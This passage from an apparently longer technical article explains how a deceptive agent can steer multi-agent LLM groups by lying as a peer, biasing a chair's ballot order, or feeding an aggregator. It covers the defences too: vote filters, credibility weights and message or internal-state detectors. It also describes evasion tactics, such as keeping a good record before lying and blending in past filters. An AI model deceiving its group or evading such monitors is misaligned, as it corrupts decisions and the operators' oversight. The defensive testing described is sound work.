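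There is less evidence about the effect of wording. In Dhayalkar's simulations, an assertive style changed the final opinions, and in experiments by Ko and colleagues, longer arguments misled agents. These results suggest that a chair could favour a patch by describing it more confidently or at greater length, though neither study tested a chair's descriptions directly. An operator can avoid the problem by showing agents the patches themselves, or by having a program fill in the same short form for each one.

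### When one agent merges the answers

An aggregator that writes the group's answer can change its content as well as the order of the options. In the "mixture of agents" design, each agent in the first layer answers the user's request alone. Each agent in the next layer reads the request and all of those answers, then writes a new answer. A single aggregator in the last layer reads the previous layer's answers and writes the final one.

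*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) compared having an aggregator model write a new answer based on the proposed ones with having the same model pick one of them, and found that writing a new answer worked significantly better. An operator who restricts the aggregator to picking therefore gives up some quality. The paper also found that a model that writes good proposals isn't always a good aggregator. For example, the model WizardLM wrote excellent proposals but struggled to merge those of other models.

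Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested the design with deceptive agents. Each group had three agents in the first layer, three in the second and one aggregator, which was always honest. The first test, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 requests, and its win rate is the share of answers that a judge model rates above those of an older GPT-4 model, after a correction for length. One deceptive agent in the second layer cut the win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%, slightly below the 38.1% that the aggregator's model scores alone.

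The deceptive agent ran Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, the largest model in the group. When a smaller model replaced it, the loss was 7.0 points with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 4.5 with Mixtral.

One of the paper's examples shows how a lie can influence an honest aggregator. A user asked what soil suits a cactus. Five agents recommended soil that drains well, while the deceptive agent cited invented studies in favour of clay and silt. The aggregator called the question "a topic of ongoing debate" and suggested a balance between the two approaches. A majority vote would have rejected the deceptive agent's answer, but an aggregator that tries to reconcile every answer includes part of the false one in its result.

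The second test, QuALITY, consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator couldn't see the passage, so it had to rely on explanations from the second layer. With only honest agents, the groups answered 93% to 97% of questions correctly. The table shows their accuracy with one deceptive agent in the second layer.

| Aggregator | What each other agent read | What the deceptive agent did | Accuracy |
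|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Whole passage | Argued for a wrong answer | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Whole passage | Also argued against the right answer | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | One part | Also argued against the right answer | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | One part | Did both and ignored the first layer | 68.5% |
| Mixtral | One part | Also argued against the right answer | 68.7% |
| Mixtral | One part | Did both and ignored the first layer | 44.3% |

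In the worst case, shown in the last row, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%. This loss is often quoted as 48.5%, but it is 48.5 percentage points, or about 52% of the original accuracy. When Wolf and colleagues removed the liar's explanation, accuracy rose to 89.4%, so the lie did much more damage than the loss of one agent's information.

The artificial set-up affected these numbers. Scores without a liar were high partly because the honest agents' instructions gave them the right answer, though they weren't allowed to state it. An aggregator that can inspect the evidence, for example by running the patches, should also be harder to fool than one that sees only explanations.

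### Which position did the most harm

Wolf and colleagues compared positions using three deceptive agents, all of which argued against the right answer. They placed a single deceptive agent only in the second layer and did not report the same comparison for it. The aggregator was Llama 3.1 (70B), and the other agents had the whole passage.

| Where the three deceptive agents sat | Accuracy if they used the first layer's answers | Accuracy if they ignored them |
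|---|---|---|
| All in the first layer | 23.2% | Does not apply |
| Two in the first, one in the second | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| One in the first, two in the second | 44.8% | 34.8% |
| All in the second layer | 64.2% | 9.0% |

Three liars directly before the aggregator did the most harm, but only if they ignored the honest agents' answers. If they took those answers into account, their lies became less effective, and liars in the first layer did more damage because honest agents in the second layer passed their arguments on. Although those honest agents had been given the right answer, the group scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

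None of these tests covers a dishonest aggregator, whose success would depend only on whether anyone checked the result.

### How well the defences worked

Wolf and colleagues based one of their defences on the election of Venice's doge, which combined five drawings of lots with four secret votes and made it hard for one family to control the outcome. The aggregator answers seven times, once for each possible selection of one, two or three explanations from the second layer, and the most common answer wins. In the worst case from QuALITY, this raised accuracy from 44% to 61%.

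The liar appears in four of the seven selections, including one that contains only its own explanation. If the aggregator always answers correctly without the liar and always fails when it sees only the liar, the liar must also succeed in the other three selections that include it to win the vote. With an independent 50% chance of success in each, the group would be right 87.5% of the time. The measured accuracy of 61% is much lower, probably because a lie that fools an aggregator once tends to fool the same model again.

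Sorting texts into two groups by similarity and dropping the smaller group worked better. Filtering the three explanations this way before the aggregator read them restored accuracy to 82%, and filtering the aggregator's seven answers gave 80%. Telling the aggregator which explanations were similar, without dropping any, gave only 55%. On AlpacaEval, both filters brought the win rate back to about 50%, slightly above the honest group's 49.2%.

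Filters of this kind treat the outlier as wrong. When the program sorts three explanations into two groups, it drops at least one, even if all three agents are honest. If only one reviewer has noticed the security hole in D, the program may drop that reviewer's warning. The deceptive agents also were not told to imitate the other agents, and Xu and colleagues found that attacks that tried to blend in usually got past a similar filter.

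### Taking power away from the chair and the aggregator

A program can set the order of votes by a fixed rule, such as order of submission. This prevents the chair from choosing an order to suit the ballots, but an adversary that knows the rule can submit its patch at the most favourable moment. Fixed positions can also give an adversary a reason to stall. In the voting procedures that Kaesberg tested, the program uses the first agent's solution if the group doesn't decide in time.

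If the program draws the order at random after the list closes, nobody can plan around it. A random order can still produce a bad result, but in the four-patch example it makes D win one time in twelve, whereas a hostile chair could make D win every time.

The program should also shuffle the ballot separately for each agent. Otherwise, if five copies of one model favour the first option, the shared order pushes all their votes the same way and their errors are more likely to add up. Each agent could also vote several times with the options in different positions. *Hearing the Order* (2025) notes that averaging over such permutations consistently reduces position bias but takes more computing. With four patches, four rotations put every patch in every position once. Lin and colleagues gained about 20 points at 160 candidates by combining shuffled lists, and about as much by having the model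 compare small groups in stages. Shuffling would still be needed if a scoring model replaced the chair, since *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models, which score answers.

When a group is choosing between patches, a program that counts votes is safer than an agent that summarises them, because the program can't misreport a 4–1 vote or soften an objection. The group can still use a model to explain the result, as long as the explanation can't change which patch the program applies. Counting works less well for open-ended reports, where there may be no matching answers to count. It also doesn't help if an adversary has already removed a patch from the ballot, so every agent should be able to add an option before the list closes.

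When a group needs a written answer, several aggregators can work independently. If three of them each recommend a patch and a program takes the majority, one dishonest aggregator can't get its choice adopted unless an honest one agrees with it. But honest aggregators that read the same lie may make the same mistake, as the seven answers from one model suggest. Using different models and giving them the original evidence helps. Comparing three long reports is harder than comparing three recommendations, and an agent that merges the reports would become the new aggregator.

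Members can also check the summary against their own answers. A security agent would notice if its objection were missing, but OpenAI's sample code for a root agent doesn't give it a chance to check. Invented claims are harder to catch, because a member may assume they came from someone else. The summary could name the member who made each claim, so that a program can ask that member to confirm it.

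These checks should use the members' first answers, because members that check a summary against views they formed during discussion may approve falsehoods they picked up there. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 agents that each had part of the evidence from a news article. After three rounds of discussion, honest groups had kept 46.5% of the critical facts, while groups with one malicious agent had kept 19.3%. The malicious agent's misinformation appeared in 58.9% of final outputs, and 37.4% of the other agents repeated it in their own conclusions. GPT-4.1 recognised all the misinformation when it had the complete article, so a checker with access to the original evidence could catch much of what the members miss.

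An adversary can misuse the check by objecting to an accurate summary. If any objection could block the decision, every member would have a veto. The program could instead attach objections to the summary and send serious ones to a person, while the vote decides which patch to apply.

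## Weighting agents by their record and testing the group with a planted adversary

If one of the five repair agents has been recommending bad patches for months, its vote should probably count for less. Weighting agents by their record would also reduce an adversary's influence without anyone having to prove what it intended.

When a group chooses between two patches, the best weights can be calculated from the agents' accuracy, provided their errors are independent and each patch is equally likely to be right beforehand. An agent that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 for its choice, and one that is right 70% of the time gives 7 to 3. Independent odds multiply, so two 70% agents that agree give odds of 5.4 to 1, and three give 12.7 to 1. The group should therefore follow the 90% agent against two 70% agents but not against three.

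When a group chooses between two options, an agent that is right half the time adds no information. One that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the group can do the opposite of what it recommends. An adversary that lies every time can no longer mislead the group once the group has an accurate record of it, so a sensible adversary would build a good record first.

### Three ways to set the weights

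Abedini and colleagues tested weights of this kind in the same discussions they used to compare hubs with other positions. The system's owner asks the agents questions with known answers, scores only the answer each agent gives before reading anyone else's, and converts each agent's scores into a weight between 0 and 1. That weight appears beside the agent's messages. The other agents have instructions to rank their peers by weight and follow the highest-ranked ones, even against a majority.

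The study used three schemes:

- Under frozen weights, the agents first answer ten warm-up questions, and each agent's weight is the square of its score. An agent that gets eight right has a weight of 0.64, which then never changes.
- Under updated weights, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner adjusts the weights on a random fifth of the questions.
- Under the combined scheme, the weights start from the warm-up scores and the owner then updates them in the same way.

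The table shows the attack success rate, which here is the share of honest agents' answers that went from right to wrong. In the last two columns, the adversary answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts lying.

| Model running the agents | No weights | Updated | Frozen | Frozen, honest warm-up | Combined, honest warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
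| Qwen3 (235B) | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Frozen weights worked very well against an adversary that lied from the start, but failed badly when it waited until after the warm-up to lie. The GPT-OSS groups, which had resisted the adversary best when no weights were used, gave in 95% of the time once it had a perfect warm-up score. A likely reason is that the instructions told the agents to defer to the highest-ranked peer, and a model that follows instructions closely would do so.

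Continued updates reversed much of the damage, but only the Ministral and Qwen3 groups were safer than they had been without weights. For the other three models, an adversary that cooperated during the warm-up did better against the combined scheme than against no defence. The table has no result for updated weights alone against an adaptive adversary. Abedini and colleagues argue that this scheme has no warm-up to exploit, which is true, but its weights take longer to become informative.

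With updated weights, the adversary's success in the MiniMax groups rose from 10% to 16%, although the paper's text says it fell for all models. The increase could be noise. Elsewhere the paper reports results for Ministral without weights in what appears to be the same setting, and those average about 67%, not 49%. A six-point difference is hard to interpret when two measurements of what appears to be the same thing differ by about 18 points.

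### How an adversary keeps a good record

The update rule is slow to lower the weight of an agent that turns adversarial. It moves each weight by 0.4 times a running average of the agent's recent errors, and each new error makes up a fifth of that average. Suppose the adversary leaves the warm-up with a weight of 1 and then gives a wrong first answer every time. If the running average starts at zero, the weight falls to 0.92 after one update, 0.61 after three and 0.42 after four, and it reaches zero after seven. Since the owner checks only a fifth of the questions, seven updates take about 35 questions on average. For the first fifteen questions or so, the adversary still has more weight than an honest agent whose weight stays at 0.64.

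An adversary could also avoid the penalty altogether by giving the right answer first and then arguing for the wrong one, because all three schemes score only the first answer. The adaptive adversary in the study didn't do this. An owner could score final answers as well, but honest agents that the adversary had misled would then lose weight too. Scoring what each agent argued for would be fairer, but it takes more work.

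An adversary's record can't expose it if it stays honest until the one decision it wants to manipulate. Abedini and colleagues mention this possibility but do not resolve it. In a repair group, such an agent could give good advice on a hundred patches and lie only about D. Its good record would then give it more weight on that decision than if every agent counted equally.

Ten questions are also too few to rank honest agents fairly. An agent that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of a perfect score and a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. In a group with four such agents, there is a 40% chance that bad luck leaves at least one of them with a starting weight of 0.36 or less.

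A program that adds up the weights would limit the harm better than an instruction to follow the top-ranked agent. Suppose four honest agents each have a weight of 0.64 and the adversary has a weight of 1. If three honest agents vote for A and the fourth mistakenly sides with the adversary, A wins by 1.92 to 1.64. But if the honest agents scored only seven out of ten, their weights are 0.49, and A loses by 1.47 to 1.49. The harder the warm-up questions are for honest agents, the more an adversary gains by answering them all correctly.

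### Why the record needs known answers

Without known answers, an owner could only measure how often each agent agrees with the others. An agent that was right when the others were wrong would then lose weight, while agents that make the same mistakes would raise one another's scores. A repair group could test its agents on past patches whose faults later came to light, mixed with new ones so that no agent can tell which are the tests. This doesn't work when the agents are voting on preferences, because there is no correct answer.

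A judge model can stand in for known answers. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent at 0.5 and update its score after each question:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how good the group's answer was. The contribution is the agent's share in that answer, and η sets the speed of learning. When the agents don't talk, the contribution can be a Shapley value, which is the average difference the agent's answer makes across all the groups it could join. When they do talk, calculating this value would require rerunning the discussion for every possible group, so a judge model reads the transcript and estimates each agent's share.

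In the main tests, three adversaries outnumbered two honest agents. The scores still helped in most cases, because the reward came from outside the group. For example, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 65% to 75.5% for agents running a Qwen2.5 model. In one set-up with a Mistral model, accuracy on open research questions fell by seven points, although the paper reports gains throughout. The models had only 3 to 7 billion parameters.

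This approach depends on the judge scoring agents correctly. Patch D passes every test the agents can see, so a judge that relies on those tests would reward the agents that recommended it. In some set-ups, Ebrahimi and colleagues also let a coordinator model combine the answers, and they assume it is honest.

### Detecting an adversary from its messages

Another approach is to look for suspicious messages. For *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on transcripts of discussions in which they had planted attackers. After each round, the network uses all the messages, and who sent them to whom, to estimate the probability that each agent is an attacker. The program then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so the others no longer receive their messages.

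In star networks of DeepSeek-V3 agents, 25% of agents answered everyday-reasoning questions wrongly before any discussion. After three rounds with attackers present, 74% were wrong without the detector and 29% with it. Both later figures include agents that were wrong from the start, so the detector cut the increase from 49 percentage points to 4.

The detector did worse when the attackers spread harmful instructions through tools. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it left more agents misbehaving in all four kinds of network (25% instead of 17% in a star). This may be because it cut off agents that would have warned the others. Wang and colleagues also point out that the detector acts only after an attacker has spoken and may already have misled some agents.

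The detector's reported accuracy at recognising attackers was mostly above 75%, and above 80% in groups whose members had different roles. These figures are hard to use because the main results don't include a false-alarm rate. If accuracy is measured over all agents, a detector that never flags anyone would score 80% in a group of five with one adversary.

False alarms matter a lot because most messages are honest. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper, studies models that inspect other agents' messages. One 12-billion-parameter inspector caught about five of every six attacks and flagged about one harmless message in nine. Suppose these rates apply to groups of five agents, each sending one message per round. In a group with one adversary, about 65% of flags would be correct. But if only one group in twenty contained an adversary, about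 93% of flags across all groups would be on honest agents' messages. The paper recommends calibrating each model's threshold on messages from the system it will monitor, since the same threshold gave very different results for two models.

Reading an agent's internal state may work better than reading its messages. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, record the numbers inside a model as it writes and measure how far they are from the average of normal runs. Their method had an F1 score of 0.94 when agents spoke in fixed rounds and 0.93 when agents worked at their own pace, compared with 0.72 and 0.38 for detectors based on who talks to whom. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attackers caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. But the method needs access to the inside of each model, so it can't monitor agents that other companies run on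 their own machines.

### The honest agent that is alone and right

All these detectors can mistake an unusual honest agent for an adversary. *BlindGuard* (2025) learns normal behaviour without examples of attacks, which should help it detect new kinds of attack. But if only one agent has read the code where D opens the hole, its messages will also look abnormal. *INFA-Guard* (2026) looks for agents that seem to be falling under an attacker's influence, then labels the most suspicious neighbour of such an agent as the attacker. An honest agent that talks a colleague out of a mistake might produce a similar pattern.

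The risk of ignoring a lone dissenter depends on why the others agree. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a lone dissenter is right only 1.5% of the time, by the earlier formula for vote margins. But if the other four always make the same mistakes, the dissenter is as likely to be right as they are.

In the earlier group of four honest agents and one adversary, with ties broken by a coin toss, removing the adversary raises accuracy from 81.9% to 89.6%, but removing an honest agent lowers it to 70.4%. When such a group is known to contain an adversary, removing a suspect therefore raises accuracy only if the detector picks the right agent at least 60% of the time. The inspector in the example above would barely meet this threshold. In an honest group, removing anyone lowers accuracy from 94.2% to 89.6%.

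Xu, Tan and colleagues try to correct suspect agents instead of removing them, by pushing a model's internal numbers back towards the normal average. Groups treated this way completed 97% of their tasks, compared with 83% for groups that isolated suspects. But if the suspect is an honest agent that has found a real fault, the correction could erase both the finding and the warning, and nobody would know the agent had objected.

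Investigating a flagged agent is safer than discarding its vote. The program can keep counting the agent's sealed vote, ask the agent for a test that demonstrates its claim, and send the disagreement to a person. This gives up some protection against a real adversary, but if the flagged agent is right, its objection still counts.

### What the ballots can reveal

An operator can also look for suspicious ballots. *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2018) defines a possible manipulator as a voter that may have gained by lying about its ranking. This means there is some other ranking that would have made a different option win if the voter had submitted it, and that ranking places the actual winner above that option.

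This test is narrower than the earlier check, which flags any agent that could change the winner by changing its ballot. In the Borda example, B won 12–11 after one of its supporters ranked A last. Any of the five agents could have changed that result, so the earlier check flags them all. The new test flags only the agent that lied. If that agent had submitted the ranking B, A, C, D, then A would have won, although the agent prefers B. If any one of the other four submits a ranking that places B above another patch, that patch still finishes behind B.

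The test works less well under plurality. In the earlier case, two honest agents voted for A, two voted for B, and the adversary voted for B although it preferred D. All three B voters are possible manipulators, because any of them might prefer D. The test also misses an adversary that votes for the bad patch it wants, because that ballot matches its real preference.

Dey and colleagues stress that no ballot can prove manipulation, since a voter can always claim that it voted honestly. They suggest that repeated flags over many elections could still be useful evidence. An operator would then need to know how often an honest agent with similar preferences gets flagged. Checking a single suspect is fast under Borda and several other rules. It is NP-complete under instant-runoff, but with four patches a program can try all 24 rankings.

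### Running the group with a planted adversary

An operator can plant an adversary in a group to measure how easily one member can steer it. The test needs decisions like those the group will face, with known answers. For a repair group, these could be past faults for which the operator has a good patch and a bad one that passes the visible tests.

The first runs should have an honest agent in the seat that the adversary will take. Leaving the seat empty would change the size of the group, and possibly the required majority, so the operator couldn't tell how much of any difference was due to the adversary. The honest runs should be repeated, because a group of language models may decide differently the second time. For instance, some of the 9% for GPT-OSS groups in the table above is probably due to this variation, since about 4% of their answers went wrong without an adversary.

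The operator then replaces the honest agent with an adversary that knows the voting rule, the required majority, the deadline and how the program breaks ties. The adversary should use the most capable model that a real member could plausibly bring, since Ko and colleagues found that more capable adversaries misled a small model more often. The operator should also read some transcripts, because an adversary may ignore its instructions, as the GPT-4o adversary in Amayuelas and colleagues' study often did.

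The adversary's goal also matters, so a repair group needs some runs where the adversary tries to get D adopted and others where it tries to block A.

The operator should run separate tests with the adversary in each position, including hub, chair and aggregator. If the agents run different models, the operator should also vary which model the adversary replaces, because that changes which models are left to oppose it.

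After that, the adversary should learn what the defences are and get several attempts to work around them. The operator can let it practise on one set of decisions and measure its success on another, so that the result doesn't depend on a trick that works only on the practice set. If the group weights its agents, this stage has to include an adversary that behaves well until it has earned a high weight.

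Finally, the operator replaces the adversary with an honest agent and runs the group with its defences still on. This shows what problems the defences cause when nobody is attacking. For example, requiring four votes instead of three keeps out more bad patches, but it also makes an entirely honest group block more good ones. For a detector, the problems include every honest agent it flags and the time someone spends reviewing the flags.

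### What to count

An operator usually cares more about whether the group's decision changed than about how many honest agents an adversary persuaded, though that count is a good way to study persuasion. Suppose an adversary without a vote, such as a chair, talks to five honest agents who then decide by majority. All five start with the right answer in each of ten decisions. The table shows three possible results.

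| What the adversary achieves | Answers turned | Attack success rate | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns two agents in every decision | 20 of 50 | 40% | 0 of 10 |
| Turns three agents in four decisions | 12 of 50 | 24% | 4 of 10 |
| Turns all five agents in two decisions | 10 of 50 | 20% | 2 of 10 |

The adversary with the highest attack success rate does the least damage, unless it also has a vote. In that case, all ten decisions in the first row end in a 3–3 tie, and the tie-breaking rule settles each one.

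At an attack success rate of 33%, a group of five honest agents could have lost its correct majority in anywhere from 0% to 55% of decisions. At 65%, the average for a hostile hub, it must have lost that majority in at least 42%. A published rate for individual agents therefore gives only a rough idea of the effect on a group's decisions, even with the same models and tasks.

The measure also doesn't count an agent that started out wrong and would have corrected itself without the adversary. Comparing the group's final decisions with and without an adversary captures this harm.

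An operator should record how often the group adopts the adversary's chosen outcome separately from other failures. Adopting a partial repair or missing the deadline is also a failure, but only adopting D opens a security hole. If the agents are choosing by preference, the operator can assign each agent a ranking, as experimenters do, and measure how often the winner changes and how far it falls in the honest agents' rankings.

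### How many trials are enough

Suppose the adversary overturns no decision in 100 independent trials. If its true success rate were 3%, this would still happen about 4.8% of the time, because 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times is 0.048. At 95% confidence, the operator can therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. In general, when there are no failures in n trials, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by n:

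| Trials without an overturned decision | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one decision in 100 trials is overturned, the limit rises to 4.7%. Many published experiments use 25 or 50 runs per setting, which is enough to reveal a serious weakness but too few to show that a group is safe.

Results from repeated runs of the same patch are correlated, so ten runs provide less evidence than ten independent trials. If an operator runs ten patches ten times each and results for the same patch have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for effective votes gives the 100 runs the weight of about 18 independent ones. Even if no decisions were overturned, the true overturn rate could plausibly be 15%. Collecting more patches is usually better than repeating the same ones.

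Comparing two defences takes more trials than finding a large weakness. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a defence cuts overturned decisions from 20% to 10%, an operator needs about 200 independent trials with the defence and 200 without it. Using the same patches in both sets can reduce that number. If the operator tests many positions, the worst result may be partly due to chance, so it is worth retesting that position with new trials before redesigning the group around it.

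These limits apply only to the adversary used in the test. In GPT-OSS groups with frozen weights, an adversary that lied from the start succeeded 2% of the time, but one that first answered ten questions honestly succeeded 95% of the time. More trials with the first adversary would have made the 2% figure more precise without revealing this weakness. A passed test therefore shows only that these adversaries didn't find a weakness on these decisions. The operator should repeat the test after any change to the models, the instructions or the voting procedure, and add any new attack methods that other researchers report.
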